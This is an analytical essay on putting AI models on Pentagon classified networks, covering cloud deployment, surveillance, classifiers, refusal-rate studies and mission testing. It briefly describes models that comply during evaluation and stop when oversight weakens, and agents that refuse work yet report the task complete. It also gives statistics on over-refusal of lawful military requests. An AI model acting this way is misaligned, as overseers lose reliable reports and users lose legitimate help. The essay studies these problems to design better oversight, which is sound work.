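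Sending a query to a distant data centre adds little delay. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a question and its answer spend roughly half a second in transit. A large model may then need a few seconds to compute the answer. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves more than 80 metres in that time, so the delay matters for locating a moving vehicle but not a building.

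| Step | Can it wait five seconds? | What a cloud model could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find: notice a possible target | Yes, since a search may take days | Search reports, images and intercepted calls |
| Fix: establish what it is and where | Yes for a building; a vehicle needs a fresh position | Compare sources and produce coordinates |
| Track: keep following it | Not from one video frame to the next | Send a drone to follow it, and predict where it will reappear |
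| Target: decide whether to attack, and with what | Usually | Rank targets, match each to a weapon, draft the order |
| Engage: carry out the attack | Not when steering at something that moves | Send the order, or the coordinates of a fixed target |
| Assess: judge the result | Yes | Compare images and recommend a second strike |

Only tracking and engaging include work that cannot wait for a cloud model, and a much smaller program can do that work on the device. Transformer describes drones of a kind already in use in Ukraine in which a vision model makes the split-second judgements on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, and everything else happens in the cloud. Another drone used there, the Bumblebee, can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. A cloud model could select the target instead, with little or no change to the drone. No human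 would then choose whom to attack, even though the large model would still run only in its data centre.

A strike on a building needs even less, because a missile that flies to given coordinates doesn't need a language model on board. If a model supplied the wrong coordinates, the missile would still fly to them just as accurately.

The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that a capable enemy will jam communications, so a weapon that depends on the cloud for every decision would be a poor one. That constraint is real, but it matters much less where American forces control the air and their communications work, and hardly at all if the cloud model finishes the target list before take-off.

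None of this is evidence that anyone has built such a system with OpenAI's models. The New York Times, as quoted by Transformer, reported that weapons able to find, rank and pursue several categories of target without human action "have yet to appear". Other safeguards may prevent such a system, and OpenAI cites its safety stack, the contract wording and the law alongside cloud deployment. But a model in a data centre can choose the target, so cloud-only deployment does not rule out such a system by itself.

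### A wall or a gradient

Anthropic had already turned down a similar arrangement. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, somebody suggested during the negotiations that the Pentagon could settle the weapons question by promising to keep Claude in the cloud, where it might synthesise intelligence before an operation but would make no decisions to kill. Anthropic reasoned that cloud and edge are no longer clearly separate, and The Atlantic describes the boundary as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now form mesh networks, relaying messages for one another, and those networks can include data centres. Commanders will want to keep drones connected, because a better connection gives the drones access to more capable models.

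The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarising the same article, also reports that the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main cloud programme, aims in part to move computing closer to the battlefield. The Atlantic's source thought it made little ethical difference if a model making battlefield decisions ran in a data centre in Virginia.

This account rests on one anonymous source familiar with Anthropic's reasoning, and the Pentagon did not respond to The Atlantic. But the technical claim does not depend on that source. Servers can sit on a regional base, on a ship, or in a truck a few kilometres from the front, between a data centre in Virginia and a drone. OpenAI's published text rules out "edge devices" but does not specify whether a server in a truck counts as one. A list of approved sites in the contract would settle that and show how many places hold the model's weights.

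Even a precise list of approved sites would not address the targeting problem, because a model at an approved site can send coordinates to a weapon anywhere. This objection is more serious than the one about the gradient.

Cloud-only deployment does even less to prevent surveillance. Glover reports that, according to The Verge's source, mass surveillance involves so much data that it is virtually impossible outside the cloud. OpenAI lists cloud deployment among its reasons for confidence about autonomous weapons, but not among its reasons for confidence about surveillance.

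### What a developer can see in an air-gapped cloud

Cloud deployment does not necessarily let a supplier watch over its service. On classified networks, the cloud is often air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or to the provider's ordinary network. These data centres run much the same software as commercial ones, but people with security clearances operate them, and new software comes in through a controlled transfer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces the arrangement to a 2013 partnership between Amazon and the American intelligence agencies, which allowed Amazon's cloud to handle classified material and later gave Anthropic its head start at the Pentagon.

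Isolating a deployed model to protect it from an enemy also prevents its developer from accessing it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic could neither monitor nor switch off deployed copies of Claude, and that it made this part of its case to the appeals court in April.

If Claude misread the same Arabic place name in every report for a month, Anthropic would learn of it only if a user complained and someone passed the complaint on to the company. Anthropic noted in the same filing that the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. That test matters more than usual in an air-gapped cloud, because the people best able to recognise a fault will not be monitoring the model after deployment.

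OpenAI says it will run and update its own safeguards. In an isolated network, that work would depend heavily on its security-cleared engineers. OpenAI has not said what share of requests these engineers can read, whether any logs leave the network, or whom the engineers may tell about what they see. The last point could matter most, because an engineer who sees an alarming request may be forbidden to describe it to an uncleared executive, who may be the one who decides whether to end the contract.

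A cloud provider usually knows how much storage and computing each customer uses, because it bills for them, but it can know this without knowing what the customer is doing. Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli army are the best public record of how much a provider knows about a customer's activities.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Sariel won Nadella's support for a customised and segregated area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The article, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

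On its own servers, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions, and Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200.

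Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's collection had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which seems to conflict with what Microsoft later found.

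The relationship was commercial and on standard terms. Microsoft (2025) said that May that its policies required human oversight and access controls, and prohibited uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law forbids. In August it added that the terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. If the reporting was right, the unit had been breaking those terms for about three years.

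Before the leak, Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and in May it reported that it had found no evidence of a breach. It cautioned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. But the calls were in Microsoft's own data centres, where the company's promise not to open customers' content in such investigations kept it from examining them.

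The Guardian published its findings on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers again did not open the stored files, and worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

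Some of the evidence had therefore been in Microsoft's own records, but the company didn't know where to look until reporters showed it. Some of its staff may have guessed much earlier. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that nobody had to spell out the purpose to executives at the Israeli subsidiary, who knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters, and that the subsidiary's head left after the inquiry. Cleared staff who work closely with the customer can only serve as a safeguard if they can pass on what they learn.

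Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but did not publish a list. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complained that outsiders still could not tell which services had stopped. Cybersecurity work and many Office and Windows licences continued.

The effect on the surveillance may have been small. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, notes that Israeli outlets quoted military officials as saying the unit had backed up its data beforehand and suffered no operational damage. The officials had an incentive to say this, but the Guardian's sources also said, according to The Decoder, that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Globes reports that the ministry's technology units have since shifted much of their cloud work to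 Amazon and Google, which agreed to build data centres in Israel partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

Berger takes the case as proof that a private company can "pull the plug" on a state's surveillance. It can, but Microsoft's terms gave it only the right to act, and it learned from a leak that it had grounds to do so. Without a leak, a supplier may go on indefinitely hosting a use that its policy forbids.

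The remedies Microsoft announced in June 2026 address part of this. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises closer review before national security contracts, a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and clearer ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous one. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) adds little about how the company will judge whether these measures work. They could bring an employee's suspicion to headquarters sooner, but they do not let the company see what a customer stores. Demanding that access would be a mistake, because a provider that opened its customers' files whenever it grew suspicious would endanger all of them, and no intelligence agency would use it. Someone on the customer's side who has access to the files and no stake in the operation has to do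 the checking.

### Where the system ends

Anyone checking such a system first has to decide how much of it to examine. According to reporting summarised in Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*, the army used Azure to transcribe and translate what it intercepted, then cross-checked the results with its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. An inspector who examined only Microsoft's cloud would have found storage and translation, which seem harmless, and missed their connection to the airstrikes. The Decoder notes that the Associated Press has reported mistranslation as one source of error in Israel's targeting systems, so a translation error in the cloud could have contributed to a death in an airstrike.

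A testable criterion would therefore define the system's boundary by where its outputs go and what they cause, wherever the model runs. The operator would keep a register of every downstream system that acts on those outputs. For the port summary, the register might show that the integrator's software turns the summary into a table of vehicles, that the table feeds a map, and that a target list draws on the map and goes to the program controlling the drones. Each entry would name the receiving system and its owner, what that system does with the output and how quickly, who can stop it, and what happens if the output is late or missing. An officer who approves the list would also have an entry, and the register would continue past that officer to the drones. It would end at an effect on a person, such as a strike, an arrest or a search, or where nothing further uses the output.

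An outsider can test the register in an exercise, on a training copy of the network with no live weapons attached. The tester has the model report a fictitious ship with a unique name, then searches every connected system for that name an hour later. If the name appears in a program missing from the register, the boundary is in the wrong place, and any safety evidence gathered inside it is incomplete.

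Secrecy makes this harder, because a downstream program may be so restricted that the office running the model doesn't know it exists. An official with access to both then has to keep the register, and the supplier doesn't need to see it. People also copy answers into emails and slides, which won't appear in a register of software connections. Logging exports from the system would record some of this copying, but the person accepting the risk should know that the rest will go unrecorded.

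With a register in place, a contract could forbid any output from reaching a weapon's control program unless a named official had approved that connection. The rule would apply equally to a model running in Virginia, in a truck near the front or on the drone itself.

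## Safeguards in and around the model

The safety stack is meant to stop users from making forbidden requests, which controls on where a model's outputs go do not do. Tillipman thinks the stack may, on paper, be "the most meaningful protection available" in OpenAI's agreement, because it can act before the harm happens. OpenAI agrees, and says other developers have reduced their technical guardrails for national security work and now rely mainly on usage policies.

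The safety stack consists of several different tools. Most of them work well only if somebody can read what users type, which few people can do on a classified network.

### What each safeguard needs

Safety training happens before the government receives the model. The developer gives the model many examples of requests with good and bad answers, and adjusts its weights until it declines the requests it should. Every copy of the model keeps this training, including copies on networks the developer cannot reach. For Anthropic, which had no access to deployed copies of Claude, training was probably the main technical safeguard left.

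A trained model has only the text it is given. If a user claims to be on a bomb disposal team and asks how a fuse works, the model cannot verify the claim. Developers also improve training by studying the model's mistakes. When the logs are secret, the developer has to invent examples of military work and may never learn that the model refuses a routine question about fuses.

Classifiers read the request, the draft answer or both, and estimate how likely it is that the text belongs to a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the software blocks the text or flags it for review. To build a classifier, engineers need a definition of the category and labelled examples of text that falls inside and outside it. The classifier may also need facts that the request doesn't contain. "List everyone who phoned this number" may be ordinary intelligence work if the number belongs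 to a foreign officer, and forbidden if it belongs to a shipping broker in Houston. On a classified network, people with security clearances have to label the real examples, and most of the developer's engineers cannot look at the cases the classifier gets wrong.

Logging and review are slower but allow more context. The log records each user's requests and the model's responses. A reviewer can read a week of one user's requests or call the user's commander. Reviewers need a security clearance and, for the most restricted programmes, separate permission to see each programme's material. A company with ten cleared reviewers might have only two who can read a particular log. If it has none, the log is useful only for a later investigation by someone else.

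Access limits are the simplest safeguard and the least affected by secrecy. The software checks an account against a list before opening a tool or a set of files, and doesn't have to understand the request. But the Pentagon decides who is on the list, and the list cannot stop an authorised user from making an improper request.

Besides cleared engineers, OpenAI promises cleared safety researchers "in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each action before it happens, which a small team could not do for a large service. OpenAI also says the researchers will help "improve systems over time", which sounds more like periodic review. The engineers' roles can conflict, because their job is to make the system useful to the same command whose conduct they may have to report. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." On that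 basis, an engineer who sees a troubling use can raise it but cannot halt the operation.

### A million requests, ten of them forbidden

Even with enough cleared staff, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of which are forbidden, and a classifier catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it would flag about 10,000 permitted requests and about 10 forbidden ones.

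- Forbidden requests flagged: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- Permitted requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

The classifier raises about 10,000 alarms each day, and about 10 are real. It is good by most standards, but permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the permitted ones produces far more false alarms than real ones.

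If the software blocks every request the classifier flags, it stops nearly all the forbidden requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Those legitimate requests are only 1% of the traffic, but most will come from people whose permitted work resembles the forbidden kind, such as bomb disposal teams. People who keep getting blocked will look for another tool.

Sending the alarms to reviewers instead takes a lot of staff. At three minutes each, 10,000 alarms a day take 500 hours to review. If a reviewer can read for six hours a shift, the service needs 83 reviewers on duty every day, or about 117 on the payroll to cover weekends, all with security clearances. Five reviewers could read 600 alarms a day. If they picked alarms at random, they would find about six of the hundred forbidden requests in ten days.

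When reviewers are scarce, a classifier that flags fewer requests can help them find more of the forbidden ones, even though it misses more itself. Suppose engineers raise the threshold until the classifier wrongly flags only 0.01% of permitted requests and catches only 7 of the day's 10 forbidden ones. It then raises about 107 alarms a day, and five reviewers can read them all in little more than an hour and find all seven. The same setting would be worse for automatic blocking, since three forbidden requests a day would go through. A service therefore needs separate thresholds for blocking and for review.

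Adding a second classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two models that both react to the word "detonator" will flag the same harmless questions. Access limits may help more, because they let reviewers spend their time on the use where a mistake would do most harm. If only 200 accounts can open a targeting tool and each sends 20 requests a day, the original classifier produces about 40 false alarms a day, which one person can read in two hours.

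To measure the 99% catch rate, a tester has to plant requests that everyone agrees are forbidden and count how many get through. Watching ordinary traffic isn't enough because, in this example, the classifier misses only one forbidden request every ten days, among 9.9 million requests it didn't flag. If the classifier catches all 300 planted requests, the tester can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests like them. OpenAI's public account of the agreement gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot judge the company's claim that it can verify its red lines.

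### When a refusal does harm

A wrong refusal that would waste a few minutes in an office can be a hazard in military work, meaning a condition that can lead to death or injury. A medic who asks how to treat nerve agent exposure may get a paragraph about the dangers of chemical weapons instead of treatment instructions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal "forces a human operator to proceed without assistance". If the unit has stopped carrying the manual, the operator may be worse off than before the model arrived.

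A refusal is more dangerous when nobody notices it. Suppose one of the forty port reports describes a plan to bomb the harbour. If the model refuses to process it and the integrator's software carries on with the other thirty-nine, the analyst receives a fluent summary that omits the most important report. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about software agents that defend computer networks. A person whose request is refused can try again or do the work by hand, but an agent might leave a system exposed and still report the task as complete.

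The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. That default is sensible for the public, but an officer whose lawful job is to rank targets can't use the product for that work. The Pentagon therefore has a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals.

### How often models refuse military requests

Campbell and colleagues took their prompts from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Johns and colleagues turned military rules into multiple-choice questions. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe.

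| Study | Test set | Models | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 veterans' questions with a high likelihood of refusal | 31 public, 3 military | 25.8% to 98.2% (public models) |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 prompts from the cyber defence contest | 3 | 6.6% to 19.5% |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics | 21 | 0% to 1.7% |

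The choice of questions explains much of the spread in results. FitzGerald and colleagues sought out questions that models would refuse, so their figures don't mean that a soldier would be refused 98% of the time. Johns and colleagues, by contrast, screened their questions to avoid violence. Even modest changes in wording matter. One model, Command R+, answered 17.5% of the veterans' questions but 69.3% of 1,500 variations that other models had produced from them.

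Comparisons within a single test are more useful. DeepSeek R1 answered two-thirds of the veterans' questions and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and has a commercial interest in showing that general ones refuse too much. But one of EdgeRunner's own models, tuned for military work, refused 96.7% of the questions, so teaching a model about military matters does not by itself change what it refuses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the questions. The researchers attribute the blanks to guardrails around the model, which are much easier to change than the model's own behaviour.

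In the cyber defence contest, the models refused most often where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, meaning closing its weak points before an attacker finds them, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, and none about reading logs. Students who said they had permission were refused more often (21.8%, against 11.6% for the rest), and a follow-up test on the same tasks suggests that the statement itself was part of the cause. An integrator who plans to tell the model that its users are authorised personnel therefore has reason to test the effect of that line first. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

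Such tests are hard to grade. FitzGerald and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't" and then had a judge model classify the matches. When they used the judge alone, it marked some complete answers as refusals because their dangerous content triggered its own safety training. Searching for phrases can miss refusals, because newer models give more varied reasons for refusing, while older ones repeated a stock sentence (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026). A judge model in that study also refused to grade some of the items.

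A low refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model's answers are right. The best models in Johns and colleagues' test got about one question in twenty wrong, an error rate much higher than any model's refusal rate.

None of the three studies measures the opposite failure, in which a model complies when it should refuse. A buyer needs both failure rates for the same version of the same model, because a model could get a perfect score on the veterans' questions by never refusing, or on a test of only forbidden requests by always refusing.

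### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A disputed contract document that the government released to The Intercept revealed the Pentagon's interest in fewer refusals. The document, numbered P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract and defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

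The government's lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The lawyer later promised the "correct document" but gave no date. As of early December 2026, that document does not appear to be public.

OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if the two sides had agreed to the phrase in early February and replaced it later that month. The 6 February signatures don't disprove OpenAI's account, since they may belong to a final P00003 with different wording. The government could settle the matter by releasing one paragraph of that version.

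The phrase's meaning is also disputed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it is "likely referring to little or no safeguards". It could also describe a model that answers the veterans' questions but still refuses to help with a massacre. The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind, and a refusal rate is meaningless without a specified set of requests. OpenAI says it does not supply "guardrails off" models, which fits the milder reading, but a company could say the same of a model with very few guardrails.

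### Refusing plainly illegal orders

Some legal scholars would base a minimum set of refusals on the law rather than company policy. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them not to. The paper warns that the alternative is "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will break the law for their principals.

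Their argument starts from the fact that governments have always needed people to carry out orders, and people can refuse. A shorter version in Lawfare cites a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival. The team would have a legal duty to refuse even if the president were immune. Fear of prison would not restrain an AI agent. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* uses the example of East Germany, where the secret police needed one percent of the population as informants in addition to its full-time staff. A state with enough AI agents could do without those people and avoid the risk that some of them would leak or disobey.

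The proposal has some support in current policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt operates "in accordance with applicable laws". The memorandum also calls for systems that are "steerable, and controllable". Those words do not specify what should happen when an operator steers the system towards a crime.

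A model that refused only plainly illegal orders might still help with harmful uses that the law does not clearly forbid. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* argues that it would not be clearly illegal to station autonomous drones in every country with orders to attack its leader if the system judged this to be in the national interest. This limits what the proposal can achieve, but it is no reason to drop this minimum requirement, since such a model would still refuse to plan the killing of prisoners.

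Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises two harder problems. The first is that a model that aims at the wording of a law may find an action that satisfies the wording but defeats the law's purpose. Recognising that purpose requires something like moral judgement, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. The second is "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law during testing and stops when oversight weakens. Experiments have shown that capable models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. This second problem affects all safety training and is a good reason to plant test requests in the live service as well as in the laboratory.

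Models may also defer to rules too readily. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. The cases were invented, and most had nothing to do with war, but they bear on the proposal because an unlawful order may also look like an official rule, and a model that doesn't check whether a rule is legitimate may be less able to notice.

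A model also cannot verify most of the facts it is given. If the prompt describes a hospital as an ammunition depot, the order to strike it looks lawful. The proposal therefore works best for orders that are illegal on their face. The Pentagon has least reason to object when a model refuses these orders, because an "any lawful use" clause never covered them.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

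OpenAI's published terms leave unclear whether the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses or the company's control of its safety stack would prevail if a safeguard blocked something the law allows. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would rather not rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its vendor's policy.

If OpenAI runs the classifier, the request stays blocked until OpenAI changes something, so the contract may hardly matter for the first few hours. Over several months, bargaining power matters more. Altman told employees to expect at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." With several suppliers on its classified networks, the Pentagon can send the request to a different model, so OpenAI's safeguards can keep OpenAI out of a particular use but cannot prevent it.

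A contract could treat mistaken blocks and deliberate ones separately. When a classifier has plainly misread a question about a fuse, a cleared duty officer could release the answer within minutes and record the reason. When a request falls in a category that both sides agreed to forbid, the block would stand until a named official had ruled on it. Nobody can release an answer that the model has declined to write, so the unit needs a fallback, such as another approved model or a human specialist. In every case the software should tell the user when part of a request has not been answered, which would have alerted the analyst who received the summary of thirty-nine reports.

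### Specifying and measuring refusals

A testable criterion starts with a written behaviour specification. For each class of request and each kind of user, it would state whether the system should answer, refuse or refer the request to a person, with borderline examples. For instance, the system would answer a user on a bomb disposal account who asks how a fuse works, but would refuse to profile the broker in Houston unless the specification names an authority that permits it and a way for the software to check that authority.

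The parties then agree on two test sets, one of permitted requests and one of forbidden requests. The permitted set should be a sample of real work, because questions chosen for being likely to trigger refusals will exaggerate how often the system refuses legitimate work. People with security clearances who work for neither the developer nor the command should write the forbidden set and keep part of it secret. Testers need to run both sets through the complete system, including the classifiers and the integrator's added instructions. They should count evasive and blank answers along with refusals, and have people check a sample of the grades.

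The results are two error rates for each class of use, one for wrong refusals and one for wrong compliance. A contract might require the system to refuse no more than 10 of 1,000 permitted requests and to comply with none of 300 forbidden ones. That would give the Pentagon most of what "minimal refusal rates" could legitimately mean, and an auditor could see that the safeguards were still there. The limits would differ by use, since a medic can tolerate fewer wrong refusals than someone drafting a leave policy.

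Finally, the contract has to name the official who may change the specification and the person at the developer who may adjust the safeguards to match. Both should sign each change and record the test results from before and after. Otherwise, an engineer who raises a threshold under pressure from an officer changes what the system forbids, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

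## Testing a model for a particular mission

A model can refuse every forbidden request and still do the permitted work badly. American policy now has official terms for whether a model's answers are good enough for a given job. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that also called for a new weapons directive, requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term in one sentence.

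### Four definitions with blanks in them

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | What the port summary would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | A list of what counts as a failure, such as leaving out a ship that carries weapons, and the number allowed per 1,000 summaries |
| Robustness | The ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unintended ones | The level, and the circumstances, such as half the reports missing or a poor translation from Arabic |
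| Steerability | The ability to "shape the internal behavior" of a system so that it works towards chosen objectives | The objectives, who sets them, and how often the model must follow a changed instruction |
| Controllability | The ability to watch how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed" | What the monitors record, who decides that action is needed, and how many minutes they have |

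Without the entries in the right-hand column, almost any system passes. Suppose a model leaves out an important report in 40% of its summaries, whether the text is clean or garbled. It maintains a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, so on a literal reading it is robust. A model that fails on 1% of clean batches and 5% of garbled ones is less robust by that definition, though any analyst would prefer it. Reliability has the same problem, since a 2% failure rate may be acceptable for an analyst who also reads the original reports but not for a target list.

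Steerability is the hardest of the four to test because of the word "internal" in its definition. A buyer without the model's weights sees only its inputs and outputs. The buyer can change one instruction (list ships by cargo instead of by arrival), run 500 batches and count how often the model complies. Compliance is probably what most commanders want, but this test reveals little about what happens inside the model. Controllability depends at least as much on the people and software around the model as on the model itself, so testing it would involve planting a fault and timing how long they take to correct it.

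Definitions this general are normal in a presidential order, because no single threshold could suit both payroll and air defence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "does emphasize the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". The missing thresholds do harm only if an official cites the four words as a standard that a system has already met.

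The memorandum leaves some of the details to others. It gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which check that a system meets its specification and works for its purpose. None of these methods appears to have become public by early December, but the agencies may still have met the deadline, because they only had to send the methods to White House officials for review, with publication "where appropriate". The closest public document is advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents, which the NSA (2026) issued with other agencies in October.

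### What the older rules cover

Until the new methods appear, testers must use older guidance, which fits language models poorly. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the Department of Defense's operational testing of AI, which checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, so it excludes every large language model on the classified networks. The Pentagon said it would extend the manual when test procedures for such systems mature.

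The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests that begin while engineers are still building a system. It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy as a discipline" and leaves emerging issues to later editions. The Pentagon has a toolkit for generative AI, which the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced in the same month as the manual. But the toolkit helps an office think through risks, which is much weaker than requiring a system to pass an operational test before anyone relies on it.

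Many of the methods in the manual and the guidebook still apply to a language model. The port summary shows how to apply them and where they need changing.

### From a mission to a test

Testers first need a written task, or graders will disagree about what went wrong. For the port, the task might be to summarize up to forty reports in English or Arabic on one page, mentioning every ship suspected of carrying weapons and stating nothing that the reports don't support. Testers would also fix the model version, the integrator's instructions, the quality of the reports and the analyst's reading time, here fifteen minutes. They would allow a serious failure, such as missing a weapons ship, in at most 1 in 1,000 summaries, and a minor one, such as a wrong arrival time, in at most 1 in 50.

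Aircraft testers know roughly where to look for trouble. In an example from the Department of Defense guidebook, they know from physics that performance changes abruptly near the speed of sound. Machine learning seldom has a comparable theory, and a model's failures can be scattered across the conditions in which it otherwise works. A model might handle batches of thirty or fifty reports but fail on batches of forty. Testing the extremes and assuming the middle is safe is often reasonable for a physical machine, but with a model it can miss important failures.

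The Department of Defense manual separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. They never see the fourth, which shares no items with the others. This independent set should resemble real operations, which means including some erroneous inputs.

A commercial language model is hard to test under that scheme, because its developer trained it on a vast amount of text before the Pentagon bought it, and testers may have no way to find out what that text included. The manual says contracts should give testers access to the training data and the trained parameters, or weights. But in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an Anthropic official said the company does not share its weights. Testing the model on reports that have never left a classified network helps,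 because they cannot have been in the training data, so a good score on them reflects ability rather than memory.

The test also needs an answer key. Two analysts could read each batch separately and mark the ships that a summary must mention, and a third could settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree about 5% of the ships, a measured error rate of 2% means little, because the uncertainty in the answer key is larger than the error rate. Weapons ships may also be so rare that a random sample contains none. In that case, testers have to add some to the reports and give the results for ordinary and altered batches separately.

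Once the data is ready, testers can run the model by itself and count its omissions and inventions. They should run each batch several times, since a model may answer the same prompt differently. They should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the reports or the spelling of a ship's name, because very small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs. If a report disappears from the summary when it moves from third place to thirtieth, the model has a fault that the average score doesn't show and that the integrator might be able to fix.

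A good score at this stage only qualifies the model for the next one. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, warned in a report on Pentagon testing that technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance". The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) likewise separates tests of the model, of the model within its system, and of the system on a realistic mission.

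A test on a realistic mission should measure the analyst and the model together. Suppose analysts working alone miss 5% of the weapons ships and the model alone misses 2%. Analysts who use the model's summary to check their own reading might miss fewer than 1%. Those who read only the summary will miss the 2% that the model misses, plus any ships they overlook in the summary. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes the worse result plausible, but only an experiment with real analysts and a real time limit can show which result occurs. The manual also calls for measuring workload, response time, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

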